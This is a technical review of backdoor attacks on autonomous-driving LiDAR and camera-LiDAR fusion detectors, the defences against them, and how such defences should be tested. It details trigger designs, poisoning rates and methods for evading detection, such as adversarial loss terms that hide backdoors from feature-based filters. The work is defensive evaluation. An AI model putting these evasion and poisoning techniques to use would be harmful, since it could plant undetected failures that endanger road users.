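Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against Xiang and colleagues' 32-point cluster, using three classifiers and eight pairs of original and target classes. For seven pairs, the attack succeeded at most 14% of the time. For the person-to-car pair, it succeeded 0–10% of the time, and the classifiers recovered the correct label 75–85% of the time. For the car-to-plant pair, however, the attack succeeded 63–94% of the time.

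They attribute the failure to similar features in the two classes, and show a plot in which one car lies among the plants. One car is weak evidence, although the defence worked much better when the target was a flower pot (6%) or a bathtub (18%).

CloudFort also appears to reduce accuracy more than Lan and colleagues suggest. With CloudFort, accuracy on clean objects was 79–85%, while Xiang and colleagues measured 88.5–91.5% for the same three classifiers without poisoning or a defence.

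Whether the four-vote rule works depends on where the trigger is. If the planes meet at the centre of a car, at least one plane in every set cuts through a ball in the middle of its roof, so no copy loses the whole ball. MIRAGE's trigger surrounds the centre of the pedestrian, so each copy would lose only about an eighth of it. Removing a larger region from each copy might help, but would also remove more of the real object.

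If the software divided a whole driving scene into eight regions, each copy of the scan would lose every road user in one region. The software would have to crop the objects first, but a disappearance backdoor suppresses the bounding boxes it needs to locate them. Even with perfect crops, ten objects at ten scans a second would require 3,200 classifications a second.

### Rotating and flipping the scan

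Geometric transforms are easier to apply to a full scene. The software rotates, mirrors or rescales the scan, runs the detector, and reverses the transform on the resulting boxes. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) tested this on KITTI with eight detectors, against adversarial attacks rather than backdoors.

One attack moved each point by up to 10 cm, and another added 164 points to the scan. The table gives mAP under attack as a percentage of mAP on clean scans. In the last column, the attacker knew the transform and optimised the attack on transformed scans.

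| Defence | Added points, average of eight detectors | Moved points, average of eight detectors | Moved points, PointPillars | Same, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 47.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Mirror the scan | 86.3% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 8.6% |
| Enlarge by 2.5% | 87.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 7.7% |
| Rotate by 22.5° | 86.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 7.7% |
| Keep a random 95% of points | 85.1% | 51.7% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
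| Delete outliers | 83.6% | 47.8% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

Rotation restored more than half of PointPillars' accuracy, but almost all of that benefit disappeared once the attacker planned for the rotation. The other detectors also gained little against such an attacker.

Unlike DUP-Net's outlier filter, the one in this study groups the scan into 20 clusters and deletes points unusually far from their cluster's centre. It was among the weaker defences against added points. When the attacker deleted 2% of the points, the filter lowered average relative mAP from 62.3% to 60.8%.

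Transforms would probably do even less against a backdoor. Adversarial points exploit the exact arrangement of a scan, which a small rotation can disturb, but a trigger such as a ball on a car's roof keeps its shape and its place on the car when the software rotates the scene. Detectors trained on rotated and mirrored scans may also have learned the trigger in those positions. Parsons and Li describe their trigger as nearly the same from every direction, so rotation is an especially unpromising defence against MIRAGE.

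Switching to a newer detector is not a reliable alternative. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent models were as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones. It also found that large voxel-based detectors were more sensitive to moved points than pillar-based ones. In the earlier study, however, the pillar-based PointPillars was the most vulnerable of the eight detectors. Zhang and colleagues had warned that their attack was poorly suited to voxel-based detectors. When they used a different kind of network to create the moved points, relative mAP for the voxel-based SECOND fell to 48%, compared with 71% under the direct attack.

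### Evidence from complete driving scans

Nobody appears to have tested a runtime backdoor filter on complete LiDAR driving scans, even in 2025 or 2026. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) covers a similar setting, but it addresses adversarial attacks rather than backdoors, on models that label individual points. A 2025 backdoor defence by Lian and colleagues, cited in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025), restores objects rather than scenes.

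Parsons and Li argue that existing filters would not neutralise MIRAGE, but they ran no defence experiments. They give three main reasons: an attacker can shape the trigger to evade the filter, strong filtering removes the sparse returns of pedestrians and cyclists, and the filters were designed for clouds of a few thousand points.

The second reason is the most convincing, because a distant pedestrian can have only a few points to lose. The first is plausible given Xiang and colleagues' results, but Parsons and Li did not optimise their own trigger against a filter, and its closely spaced copies might reveal it. The third shows only that the methods are untested at this scale, not that they fail. Outlier removal, at least, could run on Parsons and Li's poisoned scans without retraining the detector. A useful test would report, for each distance range, how many pedestrians with the trigger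 the detector finds again after filtering and how many ordinary pedestrians it loses.

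## What sensor fusion stops and what it lets through

Runtime filters usually examine one sensor at a time, but many vehicles combine camera and LiDAR data inside a single detector. Although this fusion weakens some camera triggers, experiments on KITTI show that tampering with one sensor can be enough for a backdoor attack. These results contradict the usual argument for fusion, described in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), that an attacker would have to tamper with both sensors because the system will check an odd reading from one against the other and reject it.

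### Why most trigger pixels never reach the detector

Late-fusion systems run a separate detector for each sensor and compare the finished boxes. Early-fusion systems combine the data before any boxes exist, so they give only a joint answer. Published backdoor tests have concentrated on a form of early fusion called point-level fusion, which works as follows:

1. A camera network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors.
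2. The software projects each LiDAR point onto the image, using the known positions of the two sensors.
3. It reads the camera features at that spot and attaches them to the point.
4. A 3D detector processes the enriched points and returns boxes.

For a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it, the pixel position is

u = f·X/Z + u<sub>0</sub>,  v = f·Y/Z + v<sub>0</sub>

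where f is the focal length in pixels and (u<sub>0</sub>, v<sub>0</sub>) is the image centre. With f = 720, a point 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead lands 72 pixels right of the centre.

The detector therefore receives camera features only where a LiDAR point lands. *BadFusion* found that typically only 25–35 of the 225 pixels in a 15 × 15 trigger (11–16%) coincided with a LiDAR point, and in some images none did. For a 20 × 20 trigger, the typical range was 38–55 of 400 pixels. These triggers were on the part of the car with the most LiDAR points, so a trigger elsewhere would usually keep fewer pixels.

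The surviving pixels also change from frame to frame, because the laser beams hit the car in slightly different places. The detector therefore receives a different small set of colours from a multicoloured pattern each time, which makes the pattern hard to learn. However, the loss is somewhat smaller than the pixel counts suggest. The camera network computes each feature from a neighbourhood of pixels, so a pixel without a LiDAR point can still influence a feature that the detector reads.

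### Ordinary camera triggers on three fusion models

*BadFusion* compares an attack designed for fusion with three existing camera attacks: BadDet, by Chan and colleagues; UntarOD, which also targets camera detectors; and OptimizedTrigger, which adapts an attack on image classifiers. Each existing attack poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data with a 15 × 15 pixel trigger and left the LiDAR scans unchanged. The false labels shrank the affected cars' 3D boxes by 75%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cars with the trigger whose predicted boxes shrank.

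| Attack | MVX-Net: clean mAP / ASR | Focals Conv-F: clean mAP / ASR | EPNet: clean mAP / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.75% / – | 94.83% / – | 94.38% / – |
| OptimizedTrigger | 18.90% / 49.49% | 94.74% / 5.45% | 95.41% / 95.45% |
| BadDet | 36.14% / 39.32% | 96.36% / 6.91% | 94.54% / 5.93% |
| UntarOD | 64.98% / 46.74% | 93.76% / 7.89% | 95.26% / 92.03% |
| BadFusion | 88.65% / 95.28% | 95.13% / 90.54% | 95.65% / 92.44% |

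The three ordinary attacks had almost no effect on Focals Conv-F. The detector did not learn the false labels and was as accurate on clean scenes as an unpoisoned one.

On MVX-Net, the poisoned frames damaged the detector without planting a usable backdoor. Training penalised the network for predicting full-size boxes on those frames, but it did not learn to distinguish them reliably from clean ones, so it shrank boxes whether or not the trigger was present. A box with a quarter of the correct volume has an IoU of at most 0.25 and counts as a miss. As a result, clean mAP fell from 94% to between 19% and 65%. The ASRs of 39–49% are misleading because many of those boxes would have been too small even without the trigger. A buyer would reject such a detector after an ordinary accuracy test. *BadFusion* does not explain why MVX-Net learned from the false labels and Focals Conv-F did not.

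EPNet offered much less protection. A LiDAR point rarely lands on the centre of a feature cell, so EPNet uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest cells. For a point at (100.3, 50.6), a trigger that covers only cell (100, 51) supplies 42% of the feature. Trigger pixels without a LiDAR point of their own can therefore reach the detector through a neighbouring point.

Interpolation cannot be the whole explanation, since BadDet succeeded only 6% of the time on the same model. In Chan and colleagues' original attack, the trigger sits in the corner of an object's bounding box. If the KITTI version did the same, much of the trigger would have covered the background beside the car, where the LiDAR points belong to other surfaces. Defenders cannot count on attackers placing the trigger there.

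### A trigger designed to survive fusion

The BadFusion attack puts the trigger on the part of the car where the most LiDAR points fall and gives the whole trigger one colour. The detector then receives nearly the same colour whichever pixels remain.

The attacker may not know in advance where the victim's LiDAR points will land, so a separate camera detector predicts the best spot. This detector is trained on KITTI images with the densest 15 × 15 region of each car marked. Using predicted positions instead of the true ones lowered ASR only slightly on MVX-Net, from 96.74% to 95.28%, and the differences on the other two models were similarly small.

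The trigger also worked at sizes not used in training. On MVX-Net, ASR was 90% with a 10 × 10 pixel trigger and about 98% with one 50 pixels wide. A real sticker that appears 10 pixels wide at 50 m would appear 50 pixels wide at 10 m, so the attack might work over much of the approach to a car. But all these triggers were digital, and the test used only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect. Glare, dirt and shadow would make a real sticker's colour less uniform, and ASR fell to 80% when a few of the trigger's pixels had other colours, as in an emoji.

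*BadFusion* also reports that the attack can fail when even the densest part of a car has too few LiDAR points, or when two cars overlap in the image and the trigger shrinks or removes the wrong car's box.

The attack needs carefully chosen poisoned frames. In the successful runs, the number of surviving trigger pixels followed a roughly normal distribution across the poisoned samples. With two skewed selections, ASR was 87% and 61%, and clean mAP fell to 40% with the second. Training with a larger 20 × 20 trigger at the same poisoning rate also lowered ASR, to 62%. A contributor who supplies both sensor streams can make this selection, unlike someone who drives around with a sticker.

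Altering the images did not stop the attack. On MVX-Net, ASR was 94.94% with random noise of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, and 94.98% with JPEG compression at 60% quality. Strong weight decay followed by fine-tuning, the repair tested on the same model, also left ASR above 90%. Both image changes were mild, and *BadFusion* appears to have applied them in training as well as testing, so the network could learn the altered trigger. Noise is a particularly weak defence against a plain patch, because noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels typically shifts the mean colour of a 225-pixel patch by less than one level.

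A uniform colour may therefore help an attacker in two ways. It survives the sparse sampling in fusion, and it may be hard to clean from the image, since the image-cleaning method ODPure performed worst against a solid white patch on ordinary camera detectors. Nobody appears to have tested image cleaning on a fusion model, so applying the ODPure result to fusion is an inference.

Label checks are more promising, because even a lenient comparison with an independent detector would catch a box missing 75% of its volume, though milder resizing can pass.

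### Poisoning only the LiDAR data

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the opposite case with MOBA, the rear-window plate. They added simulated plate points to the LiDAR scans, shrank the boxes and left the matching camera images unchanged. MVX-Net still learned the backdoor. On real recordings of a car with the plate, its ASR was 95.91%, slightly higher than for the three LiDAR-only detectors.

The plate was also visible to the camera in these recordings, but its material mattered more than its appearance. Paper versions of the sign had success rates of only 46–51%, and aluminium reached 37%. The 95.91% success rate came from a white paint containing titanium dioxide, which scatters laser light strongly in all directions. This suggests that the LiDAR signal activated the backdoor, as expected given that the training images never contained the sign.

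The exact percentages warrant some caution because each test probably used about 49 recordings. Many of the percentages are multiples of 1/49, such as 47/49 for the main result. With that sample size, the gap between the detailed reflectance model (95.91%) and random intensities in the simulated plate (91.83%) would be two recordings.

Fusion may have helped against weaker or different versions of the attack. With 10% of the frames poisoned, ASR was 69% on MVX-Net and 90% on the LiDAR-only VoxelNet. When the attacker deleted boxes to make cars disappear, ASR was 58% on MVX-Net and 95% on VoxelNet. Any benefit was limited, because mAP on the triggered samples still fell by 99.77%. Many cars evidently remained in the output with badly wrong boxes.

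To make cars disappear, the BadFusion attack moved their labelled boxes to half or twice the distance instead of deleting them, and 90–95% of the cars then vanished from MVX-Net's output. *BadFusion* argues that an empty label gives the network nothing to learn from. The 58% result fits that argument for MVX-Net, but MOBA on VoxelNet and the roof-object attack show that deleting boxes can work well on LiDAR detectors.

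Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that MOBA did much better than BadFusion, whose ASR was 63.26% on the same recordings. For this comparison, they rebuilt BadFusion with the "Baby on Board" sign and added LiDAR trigger points. The sign is not a single colour, so it lacks one of BadFusion's two main features. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a plain sticker would perform in front of a real camera.

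The two attacks show that a backdoor can work by compromising only one sensor. A fusion model learns from its training labels how much weight to give each input. If following a trigger in one sensor helps it predict those labels, it learns to do so even when the other sensor's data contradicts it.

Even an unpoisoned fusion model may depend heavily on one sensor. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor's data while the other stayed current. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. In one example, MVX-Net reported a pedestrian who was in the old LiDAR scan but no longer in the camera image. The study did not involve a backdoor, but it shows why an accurate camera image may not override a false LiDAR signal.

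### Newer fusion designs

The three models in the BadFusion tests all attach camera features to LiDAR points. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different approach as mainstream, combining data from all sensors on an overhead map of the scene. In a typical version, the camera network estimates how far away each part of the image is and uses those estimates to spread its features over the map. The detector then merges this with a matching map of LiDAR features. Transformer-based designs instead gather features for each candidate object from whichever parts of the image seem relevant.

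Neither design needs a LiDAR point at every image position it uses, so the protection measured on Focals Conv-F may largely disappear. The EPNet results also suggest this. But a wrong distance estimate could scatter a trigger's features over the map and weaken the trigger. Nobody appears to have published a backdoor test on camera–LiDAR models of either kind, so a buyer should not assume that they are more or less safe than MVX-Net.

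Parsons and Li describe BadMDA, a related attack on vehicles that share data with each other. A malicious vehicle sends the others crafted feature maps that make objects disappear. The attacker needs inside knowledge of the shared model, so BadMDA provides little evidence about fusion within a single car.

### Comparing the sensors' separate answers

A developer could cross-check the two sensors by running a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector alongside the fused one. The software would project the 3D boxes onto the image, match boxes that describe the same object, and compare their classes and sizes. A large, persistent disagreement would raise an alarm.

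Whether this reveals a backdoor depends on each detector's training data. The table gives the expected result when a car carries the trigger and the attacker has shrunk boxes in the training data. This result is inferred from how the detectors learn, not measured in an experiment.

| Poisoned training data | Camera-only | LiDAR-only | Fused | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker pasted into images only | Small box | Full box, or poor accuracy everywhere | Small box | Yes |
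| Plate points added to LiDAR only | Full box, or poor accuracy everywhere | Small box | Small box | Yes, if the image shows the size change |
| Real object recorded by both sensors | Small box | Small box | Small box | No |
| Same object, but LiDAR-only detector trained on separate trusted data | Small box | Full box | Small box | Yes |

A digital trigger in one sensor is the easiest case. The LiDAR-only detector receives no camera images, so it cannot learn to connect a sticker pasted into them with the shrunken boxes. It may ignore the false labels, as Focals Conv-F did, in which case comparing detectors' outputs on the road exposes the backdoor. It may instead become inaccurate everywhere, as MVX-Net did with ordinary triggers, and an ordinary accuracy test exposes that problem.

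When the trigger is a physical object, the camera and LiDAR can both record it, and both recordings can carry the same false label. Each detector may then learn its own version of the backdoor, and all three detectors will output the same wrong box. As in a label audit, at least one detector needs labels from another source, ideally from other streets and other annotators.

Annotation formats can help the defender. KITTI stores a 2D image box and a 3D box for each object, so an attacker who shrinks only the 3D boxes leaves correct labels for the camera-only detector. The defender could also project every 3D box onto the image before training and compare it with the 2D box, which would expose the mismatch without any detector.

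Some size changes are nearly invisible to the camera. If the attacker halves only the length of a car's box, the outline seen from directly behind hardly changes. MOBA's plate hangs on the rear window, and a following vehicle would see the car from that direction. If the box instead keeps its proportions but loses 75% of its volume, each side shrinks to 63% of its original length and the outline covers about 40% of its original area. The resulting IoU of roughly 0.4 should be easy to flag.

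It is also hard to judge whether sensor fusion stops clean-label attacks. MIRAGE makes LiDAR detectors report pedestrians as cars. If the attack exists only in the point cloud, a camera-only detector should still report a pedestrian. But a real device on the cars in the training data would also appear in the images, so the camera detector might learn to associate it with cars too. Parsons and Li tested only LiDAR detectors.

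Some triggers cause no disagreement between sensors. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was nearby vehicles following particular paths, which made simulated driving agents behave unsafely. Every sensor can measure those vehicles' positions correctly, because the error arises in how the agent responds to them.

An attacker could also build a backdoor that activates only when triggers are present in both sensors at once. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) describes such backdoors in models that answer written questions about images, with one trigger in the image and one in the question. A defender who searches for a trigger in one input at a time would miss them. Comparing the fused detector's output with a single-sensor detector's might work better, because the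 single-sensor detector receives only half of the trigger and may still report the object correctly.

Such attacks may be harder to build than they sound. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found that when attackers put triggers into several inputs of an image-generating model, some inputs largely controlled the backdoor and the other triggers had little effect. If driving models behave similarly, a trigger visible to both sensors may work through only one of them.

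False alarms could be the main obstacle to comparing camera and LiDAR detections. If a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector each miss 10% of objects independently, they will disagree about 18% of objects. At KITTI's average of 5.3 labelled objects per frame, about 65% of frames would contain a disagreement without any attack. Raising an alarm only when a disagreement lasts several frames would help, but distant pedestrians with few LiDAR points could still cause long disagreements.

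The vehicle also needs a rule for when the detectors disagree. It could keep every object that any detector reports, and use the larger box when sizes differ. This would counter backdoors that make objects disappear or shrink, but it would also let a phantom object through whenever one detector is backdoored, which could cause unnecessary braking. A majority rule would remove that phantom, but it would fail whenever the fused detector and one single-sensor detector shared the backdoor.

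### Consistency checks tested against other attacks

Researchers have tested related checks mainly against sensor spoofing and timing attacks. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, check a vehicle's perception against geometry rebuilt from its camera images:

1. Find distinctive points in successive images.
2. Triangulate the stable ones to obtain their positions in 3D.
3. Use the vehicle's estimated motion to predict where they should appear in the current image.
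4. Compare the prediction with the points actually found there, and raise an alarm if the error is too large.

In tests in a driving simulator, on datasets and on a real vehicle, the method reportedly detected all the spoofing attacks within 100 ms on a single CPU. The attacks included hiding obstacles and creating false ones.

One advantage of the approach against backdoors is that it calculates from matched points, so it cannot learn from false object labels. If a car with a trigger vanished from the detector's output, its points would still be in the image. But Xu and colleagues did not test a backdoor. One of their warning signs is an object that flickers in and out as distance and angle change, whereas a well-trained backdoor may hide a car steadily. It is also unclear whether the method would detect a problem if the car were still detected but its box were too short.

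AION, from Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, compares camera and LiDAR data more directly. It looks for an attacker who changes timestamps so that the vehicle combines an image with a LiDAR scan from a different moment. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small network to turn camera features and LiDAR features into vectors of 256 numbers each, so that vectors from the same moment point in the same direction.
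2. While driving, calculate the similarity S<sub>ij</sub> between camera frame i and LiDAR scan j for a few recent moments. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Find the path through this table of similarities with the highest total. With synchronised sensors, the path follows the diagonal, where i = j.
4. Raise an alarm if the total is too low.

Consecutive frames look alike, so the training should not treat them as completely unrelated. For every pair from different moments, it adds the penalty

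max(0, S<sub>ij</sub>)² · tanh(|i − j|/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the time between the frames. Neighbouring frames may stay fairly similar, while frames far apart must not.

The method detected attacks that delayed only the camera or only the LiDAR with an average AUROC of 0.95 on KITTI and nuScenes. It added 3.26 ms per frame on an older graphics card, a small part of the 50–100 ms available. The nuScenes version used BEVFusion features, so this kind of check can run on a newer fusion design.

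AION failed when the attacker delayed both sensors equally. Its AUROC was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, so the attacked sequences usually scored as more normal than the clean ones. The data from the two sensors matched, although both were out of date. A physical backdoor trigger poses a similar problem, because the camera and LiDAR both record a plate on the window and only the detector's response is wrong.

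Shahriar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and AION would probably miss even a digital trigger in one sensor. Each of AION's vectors summarises the whole scene, so a sticker on one car would barely change it. A version for backdoors would have to compare features for individual objects and find objects that the detector has missed.

Comparing inputs with each other works better when one of them has been falsified. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) looks for poisoned image-caption pairs in training data. In one test, its AUROC was still at least 0.91 when 80% of a reference set of supposedly poisoned pairs was clean. A false caption conflicts with its picture, but a camera image and a LiDAR scan of the same street still agree when someone falsifies the label. The closer equivalent for driving data is to compare each sensor's data with the label.

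Agreement between sensors does not prove that an object is real or in the right place. Khan and Hasan added matching false objects to the camera images and LiDAR scans of 400 KITTI scenes, and the perception system accepted 85.5% of them. This is weaker evidence about fusion than it seems, because the detector may have just recognised realistic LiDAR shapes. The objects came from real KITTI scenes, the final detector was PointPillars, which normally uses LiDAR alone, and they did not test a false object in only one sensor.

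The frustum attack is a stronger example. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that it compromised all eight LiDAR-only and fusion systems tested. The attacker adds false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The two sensors appear to agree because the image shows an object in the same direction and a single camera measures distance poorly. A check that only tests whether both sensors detect a car in the same direction would therefore accept a bounding box at the wrong distance.

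## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence that stops ordinary backdoors may fail against an attacker who has studied it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence. They also write that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers, which conflicts with that count. One explanation may be that many of the tests are weak. When testing the image-cleaning method ODPure, for example, Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger's appearance and did not optimise the trigger or the detector's training to survive the cleaning.

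### A five-step test

1. State what the attacker knows and controls. Someone at the roadside can only place objects, a labelling contractor can change boxes, and a supplier can change the training code. In each case, assume the attacker has the defence's code and settings, and keep secret only the random values it draws while running.
2. Identify the signal the defence relies on. For a label audit, this is the overlap between each label and a trusted detector's box. For an outlier filter, it is the distance between neighbouring points.
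3. Design poison that suppresses the signal. The attacker can rehearse by training a separate detector, running the defence on it and adjusting the poison.
4. Retrain the victim's detector on the new poison, once with the defence and once without it.
5. Report attack success rate (ASR), clean mAP and false alarms from the same runs.

Suppose a label audit accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.7. An attacker who knows this threshold shortens the labelled boxes of cars with the trigger to 70% of their true length, so every false label passes. The tester must then check whether the detector still learns the backdoor from this milder change. If it does, it will report a 4 m car with the trigger as 2.8 m long.

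The run without the defence in step 4 shows how much the attack weakens when the attacker adapts it to evade the defence. If ASR is 95% for the ordinary attack but only 20% for the adapted one, even with no defence running, the need to evade the defence has already made the attack much less effective.

For an alarm, the tester should also calculate how often an attack succeeds unnoticed, because a trigger with a lower ASR can be more dangerous if the alarm misses more of its successes. If an ordinary trigger works 98% of the time and the alarm catches 95% of the successful attacks, about 5% of attempts succeed unnoticed. If an adapted trigger works only 75% of the time but the alarm catches just 20% of its successes, 60% of attempts succeed unnoticed.

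Abad and colleagues' experiments show why attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy should be reported together. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AIBD defence cut average ASR to 0% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned. But it also cut clean accuracy to 3.5%, and accuracy was just as low when no images were poisoned. Similarly, an object detector that finds nothing would have an ASR of 0% against attacks that create phantom objects.

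### When the attacker controls training

An attacker who controls only the training data has to hide the backdoor through the choice of samples, as Qi and colleagues did with correctly labelled triggered images. An attacker who controls the training process can change the training objective. Tan and Shokri (2019) did this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* so that triggered and clean images would produce similar internal features in a classifier.

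They split the classifier into two parts: H turns an image into features, and C turns the features into a class. A second, small network D, the discriminator, looks at the features and guesses whether the image has the trigger. The classifier minimises

L(C(H(x)), y) − λ·L<sub>D</sub>(D(H(x)), B(x))

where y is the label the attacker wants, B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and L<sub>D</sub> measures the discriminator's error. The discriminator trains at the same time to make L<sub>D</sub> small. The minus sign rewards the classifier for features that confuse the discriminator.

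L<sub>D</sub> is 0.01 when the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and 0.69 when it gives 50%, which is no better than chance. With λ = 10, raising L<sub>D</sub> from 0.01 to 0.69 lowers the classifier's objective by 6.8. Correcting an image whose right class the classifier had given a probability of only 0.1% would lower it by about as much, so hiding the trigger becomes a major goal of training.

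Tan and Shokri tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, with a white 4 × 4 pixel square on 5% of the training images. They then ran two feature-based filters and retrained the classifier on the remaining data. Each cell gives the result for an ordinary backdoor, then the result for the adaptive one.

| Classifier and data | Poison left by spectral signatures | ASR after spectral signatures | ASR after activation clustering |
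|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% / 63.0% | 1.1% / 97.3% | 1.7% / 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% / 68.5% | 0.0% / 89.9% | 0.0% / 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% / 46.9% | 1.5% / 97.3% | 1.9% / 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% / 54.4% | 0.3% / 90.3% | 1.1% / 74.3% |

On GTSRB, the spectral-signatures filter did worse than random deletion. It deleted 69% of the target class but left 54–68% of the poison, while deleting the same share at random would have left about 31%. The clustering test favoured the defender, because Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster with the larger share of poison.

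These results apply to a defender who computes features with the attacker's model. A defender who has the data can train a new network on it, and the attacker's extra loss term then does not affect the features. The results for the ordinary backdoor suggest that both filters would work well in that case. A company that receives a detector and its training data should therefore not use that detector to screen the data.

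Tan and Shokri also attacked a repair that compares each unit's average activation on clean and triggered images and removes the units with the largest difference. The attacker divides the activations of the backdoor's units by 100,000 or more and retrains the network to work with the smaller values. The difference shrinks by the same factor, so the repair removes useful units first. On GTSRB with DenseNet, the repair removed the ordinary backdoor and reduced accuracy by about 8%. Accuracy collapsed and ASR rose when the repair was used against the adapted backdoor.

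The discriminator method also weakened this repair, but it needed 1,000 passes through the data instead of 30. In two of the four combinations of classifier and dataset, the repair failed even against the ordinary backdoor, so Tan and Shokri left those two combinations out.

A supplier of object detectors could apply the same idea to the features of each bounding box. The adaptive test of TRACE, the alarm that changes backgrounds and adds stop signs, already used a similar penalty on camera detectors.

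### Why published success rates cannot be ranked

The definition of ASR by Abbasi and colleagues leaves each study free to choose which misbehaviour it counts. Suppose 100 cars carry a trigger. The detector misses 60, halves the length of 20, calls 10 pedestrians and reports 10 correctly. The same output gives six different success rates:

| What the study measures | ASR |
|---|---|
| Cars missed | 60% |
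| Cars relabelled | 10% |
| Cars with shortened boxes, out of all 100 | 20% |
| Cars with shortened boxes, out of those still reported as cars | 67% |
| Average loss of length among those still reported as cars | 33% |
| Cars with any error | 90% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues seem to define the attack success rate (ASR) for resizing attacks as an average amount of shrinkage, but they may have counted the cars whose bounding boxes shrank, since many of their percentages match whole numbers of recordings out of 49. A count would need a minimum amount of shrinkage, because a box that loses 2% of its length is harmless.

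Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence boxes, so more objects count as missed and fewer phantom or mislabelled objects remain. Parsons and Li found that a higher threshold hardly changed the total number of pedestrians and cyclists their attack disrupted, but many went from being reported as cars to being missed. A study should therefore report ASR at several thresholds, including the one the vehicle uses.

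Poisoning rates are just as hard to compare. In Tan and Shokri's tests, 5% of all images amounted to 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on GTSRB. For MIRAGE, Parsons and Li's clean-label LiDAR attack, 0.5% of the frames amounted to about 0.1% of the labelled objects. Reporting the numbers of poisoned frames and poisoned objects, along with the size of the dataset, would avoid the confusion.

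### Controls for the trigger and the training run

A trigger can cause errors without a backdoor, simply by covering an object or adding many points near it. To separate the two effects, a tester needs an unpoisoned detector and a poisoned one, each tested with and without the trigger. Suppose these are the shares of pedestrians they miss:

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned detector | 10% | 70% |
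| Poisoned detector | 12% | 90% |

The trigger adds 78 percentage points for the poisoned detector and 60 for the unpoisoned one, so the backdoor accounts for only 18 of the 78. Training-time defences cannot remove the other 60, because those errors don't come from poisoned data. Without the top row, a tester might blame a good defence for failing to remove these errors.

A random trigger answers a different question, namely whether the attacker's careful design matters. Several training runs with different random seeds show how much the result depends on luck, and physical trials show whether the trigger works through a real sensor. Neither MIRAGE nor MOBA, Chaturvedi and colleagues' rear-window plate attack, has all of these controls:

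| Control | MIRAGE | MOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned detector shown the trigger | No | No |
| Random or look-alike trigger | Yes, a random sphere | Partly, paper signs |
| Several training seeds | No | None reported |
| Physical trials over distance and angle | No | Yes, with few trials per angle |

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their paper signs as non-reflective, yet the signs still had success rates of about 50%. In their material data, paper has a diffuse reflectance of about 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the titanium dioxide paint on the plate and 0.10 for aluminium. The paper signs are therefore weaker triggers, and tests with them cannot show how often boxes would shrink without a trigger.

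A comparison of shapes in MIRAGE hints at what the missing control would show. Parsons and Li spread the same number of points through a car-shaped box instead of a sphere, with 2% of the frames poisoned. The box disrupted detection of 44% of pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 97% for the sphere. Extra points alone therefore do not explain the damage, but a dense cluster might still hide people from an unpoisoned detector.

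MIRAGE also does not include a detector given the same extra training on clean data. Clean mAP fell from 63.6% to 57.5% after training with the optimised trigger and to 55.9% with the random one. Parsons and Li attribute almost all of this loss to the extra training rather than to the poison. But both detectors trained on poisoned frames, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

The random seed can affect how well a defence works, as well as how well an attack works. Abad and colleagues repeated one simple patch attack ten times against each of several defences on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Since a manufacturer may install one trained model in every vehicle, a defence that fails in one training run out of ten could leave the whole fleet exposed. Evaluations should therefore report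 the worst run alongside the average.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For MIRAGE's misclassification rate of 73% in 200 trials, the formula gives a margin of ±6 percentage points, or a range of about 67–79%. The random sphere's 42% is far below that range. On the detector SECOND, the random sphere's lead of 56.5% to 47.5% could be due to chance, because the margin on that 9-point difference is roughly ±10 points if the two sets of trials are independent.

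These intervals cover only the choice of test objects, not differences between training runs.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true success rate could easily be above zero. An attack with a true success rate of p would fail 100 times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to about 5% at p = 3%. A true rate of about 3% is therefore still plausible after 100 failures, and ruling out rates above 0.1% by the same standard takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

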